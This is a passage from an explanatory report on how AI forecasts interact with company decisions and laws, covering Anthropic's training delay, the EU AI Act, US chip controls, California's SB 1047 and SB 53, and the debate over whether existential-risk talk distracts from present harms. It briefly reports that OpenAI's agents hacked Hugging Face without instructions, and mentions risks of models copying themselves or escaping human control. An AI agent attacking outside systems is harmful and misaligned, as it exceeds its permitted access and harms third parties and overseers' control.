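| Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | about 4 weeks |

The delays grow for the later milestone because each new generation of models is delayed in turn. The figures for the longer wait are high because Lifland assumed that the wait started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. All the figures are medians of very wide ranges.

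Olle Häggström, a critic of the AI race, thinks 14 days is absurdly little. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe choice is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changes the 50 to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so a full 14-day wait for each would total 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, which may be partly why Lifland's estimates are lower.

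Lifland welcomes the waiting period, partly because it lets a company practise a technique it may later need on a larger scale. He is less impressed by the pretraining delay. In his model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime, which Amodei says will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The two men may be measuring different things, since a model can come out several weeks late even if the research that matters most for the next one has barely slowed.

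Their deeper disagreement is about how long a slowdown has to be. In Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Amodei defends six weeks as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowing down, much longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing.

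Others doubt that Anthropic has given up much. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining a batch of models and would have spent this time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. Outsiders can't tell from the essay alone. Anthropic has already agreed to let evaluators work inside the company, and they could compare the delay with plans written before the decision.

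It is also unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. The Straits Times attributes the length of the delay, 14 days instead of the proposed 60 to 90, partly to pressure from investors. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company had completed an $81 billion share offering less than two weeks earlier. Yet its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise might suggest that investors don't mind a short delay, but it might also be unrelated, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

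### Telling cause from prediction

Money and progress can follow a bold forecast without being caused by it. If investors and forecasters were both reacting to the same laboratory results, the money would have come anyway. A few kinds of evidence could help show whether the forecast made a difference.

The Technium, a blog about technology, describes a trend curve that predicted a Moon landing decades earlier than even optimists such as Arthur C. Clarke expected. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, on the curve's schedule, and the Americans reached the Moon 12 years later. The blog raises the question of whether the curve was a self-fulfilling prophecy or revealed a deeper trend. The secrecy of the Soviet programme favours the second explanation, since its engineers were probably not setting their deadlines by the curve. But they may well have been racing the Americans, in which case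 expectations about a rival still influenced their work.

The equivalent test for AI would compare developers with similar funding, talent and chips but different beliefs about AGI. It would be hard to run because believing in AGI has helped companies raise that funding.

When people use a forecast as a target, results should cluster around it, because those who fall behind get extra help and those who are ahead have less reason to hurry. AI results don't follow this pattern. On FrontierMath, for example, models scored nearly three times what Todd had forecast, so the companies weren't aiming for his number. This is good evidence against a loop like that of the chip roadmap, in which everyone works to the same figure. It is little evidence for or against a looser loop, in which the general promise of AGI brings in money and the results then exceed everyone's forecast.

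To test for the looser loop, researchers would have to show that spending rose after expectations changed, by more than technical results or sales could explain, and that the extra spending sped up progress. The second is plausible, given how much forecasts based on computing power depend on its rate of growth. The first is harder to show, because revenue from customers who pay for what models already do now covers much of the spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. Promises probably mattered more when the companies had little to sell.

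Amodei's history is a small piece of evidence about whether forecasts prompt caution. Expecting dangerous AI evidently did not make him slow down until he had seen some of it happen. He was working on AI's risks by 2016, but he saw little sense in a pause in 2023. He changed his mind after AI research sped up and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

When people act on a warning and the predicted event doesn't happen, it is hard to tell whether the warning was right. If no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecast may have been wrong, or people may have heeded it and slowed down. Forecasters can address this by publishing in advance one forecast for the case in which people act and another for the case in which they don't. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this kind, which estimate how timelines would change under different investment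 or diplomatic choices. Lifland's figures for the waiting periods are an example. They imply that Anthropic's current measures will delay the milestone by a few weeks at most, so if it arrives in 2029 and nobody has taken stronger measures, Anthropic's can't explain most of the delay.

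## How have expectations changed laws and public institutions?

Governments also act on expectations about AI, and they usually have to give their reasons in public documents. Five measures from the European Union, Britain and the United States show what officials expected, what they created, and what happened when the expectation or the government changed. None of the documents relies on a predicted date for AGI. Officials justified the measures by citing dangers that more capable models could bring, or the advantages of leading the field.

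### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use and set strict duties for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Negotiators agreed to add such duties in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

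The heaviest of these duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely. The examples in the Act's preamble include discrimination and disinformation, which were already familiar problems, as well as failures of human control and models that copy themselves or train other models. Training other models comes close to recursive self-improvement, though the Act doesn't use that term.

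The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can contest this, and the Commission can also classify smaller models as carrying systemic risk. Developers of models in this category must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Developers use four to six times as much computing power every year, so a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Negotiators set the threshold near the size of the largest training runs when they reached agreement in December 2023. At fivefold annual growth, the largest runs would have grown about 14-fold by August 2025, when the duties began to apply, and the threshold was by then well below them. The Commission can change the threshold, and the Act requires it to consider improvements in hardware and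 algorithms when it does.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, and the Commission wanted to make the rules cheaper to follow. Forecasts of AGI had little to do with the proposal. The Commission didn't propose postponing the systemic-risk duties, and its power to fine developers who break them began in August 2026.

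### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce started that spring with £100 million. Its mission was to help "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Its staff can do this without a correct forecast, by testing each new model and reporting what has changed. But the institute depends on companies' cooperation and can't stop them from releasing a model.

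The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, not bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to study how people might lose control of advanced AI.

Labour had also planned a law for the companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The institute did not need a new law, so the delay did not affect its work.

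### American chip controls

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It warned that China could use the chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Two years later, *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard* (2024) called keeping the American lead in the most advanced AI models vital to national security in the coming years.

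The Commerce Department revised its chip export rules several times. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded to the first version by designing slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China, and a year later the department restricted those too. In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency, the department published a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the system, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

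Trump then loosened the older controls. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The next month the Commerce Department began judging licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

Both administrations wanted the United States to lead in AI. Biden's officials tried to protect the lead by withholding chips from China, while supporters of Trump's policy argued that selling them would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A forecast of when the most important AI systems will arrive could help decide between the two policies. China can't easily replace the missing chips in time if those systems are two years away, but if they are 15 years away, it has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a stronger reason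 to.

### California's two bills

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A 2023 executive order by President Biden had already required developers to report training runs above the same number of operations. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. No AI model had caused harm on that scale, so the bill was based almost entirely on expected capabilities.

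Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, and that the bill didn't consider whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence. In June 2025, an expert group he had asked for advice reported that evidence of AI risks involving weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft, and recommended more transparency.

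Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Wiener kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but left out the shutdown requirement. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise certain safety concerns.

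Newsom therefore accepted a threshold much like the one he had criticised. A poorly chosen threshold mattered less this time, because SB 53 mostly makes companies disclose what they do. The legislature also expected the law to become outdated. It required state officials to review the definitions every year from 2027, and acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day need rules as well.

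In December 2025 Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people, so for now it includes programs that recommend films. Trump gave his science adviser until 28 November to draft a new definition for Congress.

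The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with Trump the same day. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves.

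Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in a technology that, in his words, "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Four officials lead the Force, including Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson.

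The White House's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and is also meant to prevent excessive regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). By 16 October, the Force had started work and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force's report is due in February 2027.

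Trump's earlier policy had paid much less attention to risk. Within hours of returning to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, and three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). By June 2026 he had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), which has a section on deploying frontier models securely. It also told officials to hire more cybersecurity specialists and look for money for AI that finds software vulnerabilities. The emphasis on computer security suggests that officials were responding at least partly to what models could already do.

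### Harms already seen and capabilities still expected

The AI Act contains some rules based on past harm and others based largely on expected harm. When lawmakers wrote the duties for high-risk uses, they could point to damage that had already happened. In the Netherlands, for example, the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. The systemic-risk duties also cover some known harms, but lawmakers justified them largely by what more advanced models might do.

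The EU AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and its duties for models that pose systemic risk followed that August. The European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, where many of the known harms had occurred.

American officials have also cited both present harms and expected capabilities to justify AI policy. They defended the controls on chip exports to China by pointing to its human rights abuses as well as the weapons it might develop. The Biden White House's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, listed fraud, bias and the displacement of workers alongside risks to national security. California's SB 53 is the clearest case of a law about expected capabilities, since its main duties concern disasters that no AI model had caused when it passed.

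A danger can go from expected to known while a law stays the same. When negotiators settled the systemic-risk rules in 2023, serious hacking by AI agents acting without instructions was mostly a forecast, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

### How fast governments and forecasts moved

The five measures took very different amounts of time. The table compares each with a forecast that changed over roughly the same period. The forecasters and their definitions differ, so the rows can't be compared with one another.

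| Measure | Time taken | Change in a forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU systemic-risk duties, from the first draft of the Act to application | 4 years 3 months (April 2021 to August 2025) | Metaculus: about 2070 in 2020, about 2033 in early 2026 |
| US chip controls, from the first rules to the first major revision | 1 year (October 2022 to October 2023) | Surveyed AI researchers: 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 |
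| UK institute, from taskforce to launch | about 7 months (April to November 2023) | Part of the same shift among researchers |
| SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 1 year (January 2025 to January 2026) | Jurkovic: end of 2027 in December 2024, end of 2029 in February 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force, from its start to its report | 120 days | Lifland: January 2030 in August 2026, then 2027 for a harder milestone in November |

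In 2020 Metaculus users expected AGI in about 50 years, so a law that took as long as the EU's would have taken roughly a twelfth of that time. By early 2026 they expected it in about seven years, and the same process would have taken three-fifths of that time. If the AI Futures Project's latest dates are right, such a law would come too late.

Forecasts can also move later. Over roughly the period in which California introduced and passed SB 53, Jurkovic's median date moved two years later. Wiener didn't need to rewrite the bill, because its duties apply to companies that train very large models and don't depend on when AGI arrives. The EU's systemic-risk duties are similar, although someone has to keep the computing threshold in both laws up to date.

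One advantage of the long negotiations in Brussels was that lawmakers could add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, whereas they would have had to amend a law passed in 2022.

Measures that a president or a department could adopt alone were quick to introduce and easy to reverse. Biden's 2023 executive order lasted less than 15 months. The worldwide chip licensing system lasted four months, and most of its requirements never took effect. The computing threshold in Biden's order remained in law after the order ended because California wrote the same number into a statute.

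### Three competing visions

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, sort the competing pictures of AI's future into three groups and study one text from each. They compare each text's account of the future, society, the role of science and technology, and how much control people still have.

| Vision | Text | What happens without a change of course | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
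| Existential risk | *The Problem*, by MIRI | Superintelligence disempowers or kills everyone | An international off switch |
| Accelerationism | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen | Regulation and fear cause stagnation | Free markets and faster technology |
| Critical AI scholarship | The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | AI deepens existing inequality | Community control and the right to refuse harmful systems |

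Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. They think this view has entered policy and narrowed the choices governments consider. They would prefer governments to watch what AI systems do in practice and adjust the rules as they learn.

The five cases partly support this. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that the computing threshold in Biden's order measures danger by size without accounting for how people use a model. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047. Andreessen's hostility to regulation also resembles the aims of Trump's January 2025 order.

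Their account of the EU is less convincing. They describe critical scholarship as an influence on the AI Act and say that the Act focuses on present harms instead of speculative risks, but its preamble mentions the speculative risk of models copying themselves. They also criticise the Act for assuming that officials can label risks once and manage them permanently. However, the Commission can change both the computing threshold and the list of high-risk uses, and developers must keep assessing models that pose systemic risk. The Act may still adapt too slowly.

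They describe Britain's institute as covering both catastrophic risks and critical scholars' concerns, such as bias. That fits the original institute better than the renamed one, since the government announced in February 2025 that it would not focus on bias.

The chip controls don't fit neatly into any of the three visions. They are mainly about which country leads, which isn't what Andreessen, MIRI and DAIR disagree about. Oldenburg and Papyshev notice a nationalist element in American policy, which they link to Trump's return. But Biden's officials had also made American leadership a goal, and used it to justify trade restrictions that an accelerationist would probably dislike.

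A single measure can also combine elements of different visions. The Super Intelligence Force is meant to keep the United States ahead and prevent overregulation, yet it began by demanding incident reports. None of the five governments or legislatures adopted MIRI's main proposal, an international halt. The closest measure was SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models, but Newsom vetoed it.

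### Whose picture of the future reaches officials

Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. The wording of official documents gives a partial answer. In July 2023 seven AI companies agreed with the Biden White House to examine certain risks in their models, including the capacity to copy themselves. That October the G7 group of wealthy democracies published a code of conduct with a longer list, which added the risk of models training other models. The list in the AI Act's preamble repeats much of the G7 code, in places almost word for word. So a concern that AI companies had helped put into a voluntary agreement was in European law a year later. The documents are weaker evidence of where the concern began, because the companies may have got it from safety researchers.

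Campaign groups have had a more direct influence in California. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director is Dan Hendrycks, co-sponsored SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta were among the bill's opponents. Governor Newsom heard from both sides before he vetoed it, but the veto doesn't prove that the companies persuaded him.

The EU consulted widely on its draft AI Act. Oldenburg and Papyshev discuss a study of 302 responses, which found that groups framed the dangers of AI in different and often conflicting ways, and that they disagreed with lawmakers about how the nature of AI should affect regulation. The responses show who tried to influence the Act, but not whose views lawmakers accepted.

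At the 2023 Bletchley summit, governments also commissioned a joint scientific assessment, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). The interim version had 75 contributors. Thirty countries, the EU and the United Nations nominated members of its expert panel, and the British institute hosted its secretariat. The writers and advisers included a researcher from the forecasting group Epoch AI and people with views as different as Stuart Russell's and Arvind Narayanan's.

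The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI gave officials conflicting forecasts. Some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. One of the report's advisers, Paul Christiano, left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, so at least one person with strong views about the future of AI took them into government.

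The consultation on the new name for AI was much narrower. Trump asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes were for "super intelligence". Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation.

The Force is supposed to hear from more people, including consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026). Trump did not name independent forecasters or academic researchers, though public interest groups could include some. After the September meeting with company heads, Clayton said the consensus was that leading in AI mattered most for national security. The companies' leaders had therefore made their case to him before the Force began to consult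 anyone else.

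## Does attention to future AI draw attention away from present harms?

Critics of AI companies have long objected to that kind of access. They argue that company leaders who talk to officials about superintelligence take up time that officials could spend on harms AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests and discrimination in housing. Critics make a similar complaint about newspapers and research funders.

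### The distraction claim

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) quotes a 2016 article by the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford, who called warnings about superintelligence a distraction from the sexism and racism that developers were building into algorithms. The complaint became much more common in 2023, after the heads of several AI companies signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

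In their Scientific American reply, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of DAIR and the linguist Emily Bender accused company laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. According to Sætra and Danaher (2023) in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, the AI researcher Mark Riedl objected that research funding and attention are limited.

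*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, explains why predictions of dramatic futures might suit companies. If superintelligence turns out to be controllable, profits continue, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Worrying about it therefore costs a company nothing in the near term, whereas a rule against discrimination or manipulation might cost it money. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a counterexample, since it would delay frontier companies and cost them money now. A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, also argues that talk of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

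Loi and colleagues accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but think one common way of weighing them always puts them ahead of everything else. If someone multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, the result exceeds any harm to people alive today. A larger budget wouldn't help, because the same calculation would also favour spending the extra money on long-term risks.

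The claim covers three resources: public attention, research money and effort, and legislative time. Each needs its own evidence because one can shift without the others. For example, a foundation could move all its grants to the study of superintelligence while newspaper readers went on worrying about biased algorithms.

### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public attention in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part only once. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

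In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Other groups read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the groups' answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant after adjustment.

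| Rating | February | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less concerned about present harms. The only result that favours the distraction claim is a 0.42-point fall in this concern in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. The June figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as May's, at least among Americans. Hoes and Gilardi did not retest British readers.

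In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, and more capable of doing so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. As *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out, these ratings may mean only that people think catastrophe is less probable, not that they care less about it. The same post overstates the experimental results when it says that existential warnings clearly increase concern about present harms, because only the February increase was statistically significant.

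This is good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people forget about bias or misinformation, but it can't show what years of such headlines would do. The experimenters also chose what everyone read. Outside an experiment, a newspaper editor who runs a story about extinction may have to drop one about a faulty welfare algorithm, so readers never see it.

Ratings also differ from budgets, because a participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while a foundation with $10 million has less for one if it gives more to the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments do not establish whether existential warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulation. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself claimed only that discussion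 of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

### What happened in 2023

Concern about existential risk rose quickly in the spring of 2023, so researchers could look for its effects outside a survey. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* relies partly on Grunewald's analysis of five indicators, published later that year. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side of the debate.

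| Indicator | Finding | Reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government policy | Biden's October 2023 order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs | Three of the four sessions on risk at the Bletchley summit dealt with subjects related to existential risk |
| Google searches | Little or no effect on most present-harm topics | The result depends on an assumed causal model |
| Twitter followers | Critics of present harms gained followers at least as fast as before | Some may have gained them by arguing about existential risk |
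| Grants | Groups working on present harms received large new grants | The data cover two foundations, which may take many months to change course |
| Environmentalism | No clear sign that climate change had crowded out work on air pollution | The two fields may not be comparable |

In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though without a timetable.

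The analysis of searches is harder to interpret. Interest in existential risk and interest in present harms could both rise because more people are reading about AI, so Grunewald adjusts for general interest in AI and assumes that nothing else affects both. If that assumption holds, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk reduced searches about copyright by 0.3 standard deviations and increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by the same amount. Searches about copyright still rose over the period, so the model implies only that they would otherwise have risen faster.

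Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was about −0.1, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. The model also implies that interest in existential risk slightly reduced interest in Paul Christiano, who is known for working on that risk. This odd result is a reason not to rely much on any of the small effects.

Grunewald called each indicator weak and the overall result only "some reason" to think that concern about existential risk had not drawn attention or resources away from present harms. The evidence covers less than a year and doesn't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Grants for present harms rose, but perhaps they would have risen faster.

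### Research effort and money

A newer study, *Whose Safety?* (2026), covers a longer period. It counted papers at conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. Papers on AI safety rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all accepted papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent.

Safety's share therefore rose by almost six percentage points while the overall share of ethics changed little, so most of the gain must have come from a fall in the share of other AI research. At the machine-learning and language conferences, however, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025. Researchers there may have moved from ethics to safety, or the conferences may have grown mainly by attracting people who would never have worked on ethics.

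*Whose Safety?* is mainly about research on racial harm. At the four machine-learning conferences, where most safety research appears, only 30 of 3,307 safety and ethics papers focused on race. Work on race remained a constant share of ethics research while safety research grew. The figures therefore show that the new interest in safety did little to help research on race, but they don't show that it drew attention away from that work.

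Some AI safety papers also address problems that can harm people who use AI today. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the field's distinctive topics include software bugs and backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model.

Money is divided far less evenly. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites more than $600 million received by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk. Each sum exceeds the $200 million minimum that the ten foundations promised for present harms.

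These totals would support the distraction claim only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. According to Baum, people who come to AI through concern for the very long term compare it with nuclear war and climate change, not with biased sentencing software. If they stopped worrying about superintelligence, many would probably fund work on pandemics rather than on present harms from AI. The distraction claim is more plausible for government research agencies and general-purpose foundations, which might well fund either kind of AI work. A good test would be to track the same funders' grants over several years.

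### Legislators' time

Talk of superintelligence does not seem to be crowding out other subjects among US state legislators. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by state AI committees. Of the reports it examined, 44 per cent discussed misinformation and 27 per cent discussed problems such as overreliance on AI. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals, although 48 per cent of a comparison sample of academic papers did.

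*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) studied debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments. Loss of jobs and income made up 53 per cent of the discussion of threats. Copyright and the protection of media and creative work were the largest topic in proposals for regulation, although Grunewald's model had shown the clearest sign of distraction on copyright. The study covers only debates about work, so it can't show how much time parliaments spent on extinction.

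*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee said fears about AI threatening human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

Laws about catastrophic risk do take up legislative time. Illinois followed California and New York in passing one, which takes effect in January 2027, according to NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen*. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems in 2024, the same year he vetoed SB 1047. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, but anyone can check which bills Newsom signed.

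The European Commission's proposal to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, but not its systemic-risk duties, looks more like the distraction critics fear. But the Commission's reasons were late standards and cost, so the proposal was a result of distraction only if attention to existential risk had diverted the people who should have been writing the standards.

Arvind Narayanan, who once accepted the distraction argument, has publicly said he was wrong. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he distinguishes two versions of the argument, one about individual opinion and one about the coalitions that lobby governments, and says he thinks events have supported neither. He thinks that since Biden's 2023 order the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts, despite their reluctance to work together. The post itself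 argues that there has been harm in the opposite direction, because the word "safety" became so closely associated with AI ethics in Trump's Washington that officials were less willing to hear about existential risk.

### Cooperation without agreement

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the division between people who focus on present harms and people who focus on the long term a mistake. They argue that people worried about the long term should pay attention to present problems, because the policies, research directions and partnerships chosen now may limit later choices. A regulator that learns to inspect hiring software, for example, will have inspectors and legal powers when more capable systems arrive. People working on present harms could in turn use the forecasts and contingency plans made by those who focus on the long term.

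Baum would redraw the line between the camps. He would put everyone who wants AI to benefit society on one side, whatever dates they have in mind, and those who pursue AI for its intellectual interest on the other. He suggests three joint projects:

- making it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work;
- technical research that makes any AI system less likely to cause unintended harm;
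- policies that bring technical expertise into government.

He would often start with present harms, because more researchers and officials already care about them. If the habit of caring about consequences lasts, people will still have it when today's distant problems become current.

Some technical research in AI ethics and AI safety already overlaps. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) points out that both fields study why models produce the outputs they do, though ethics researchers usually call this transparency and safety researchers call it interpretability.

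Stix and Maas ask for less agreement than Baum does. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons without settling which reasons are right. They recommend it when a problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. Limits on military AI are one of their examples. One supporter may fear that a current weapon will misidentify civilians, while another may fear that armies will eventually lose control of much more capable systems.

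Stix and Maas also cite scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s, kept to a few concrete goals, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting these missiles. By contrast, they add, a public quarrel in 2003 may have reduced nanotechnologists' political influence. But a few chosen cases can't show that unity usually works. Stix and Maas also warn that such agreements may break down when circumstances change, or become so vague that they commit nobody to anything.

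Not everyone in this debate wants to cooperate. Sætra and Danaher suggest that the camps compare dangers by likelihood and impact, as companies do, but they doubt that critics who trace concern about existential risk to eugenics would join in. Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Loi and colleagues think real dialogue is impossible while one side's calculations always override the other's concerns.

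In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) defends a more modest use of that arithmetic. The worse a possible disaster, he argues, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He notes that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and says the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity should be no higher. This is a reason to take extinction seriously, but it doesn't require spending all the available money on preventing it, and Price wants the same community to deal with both kinds of risk. Stix and Maas's approach avoids the dispute, since two groups can support the same inspection law without agreeing on what a future life is worth.

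### A shared policy and a real conflict

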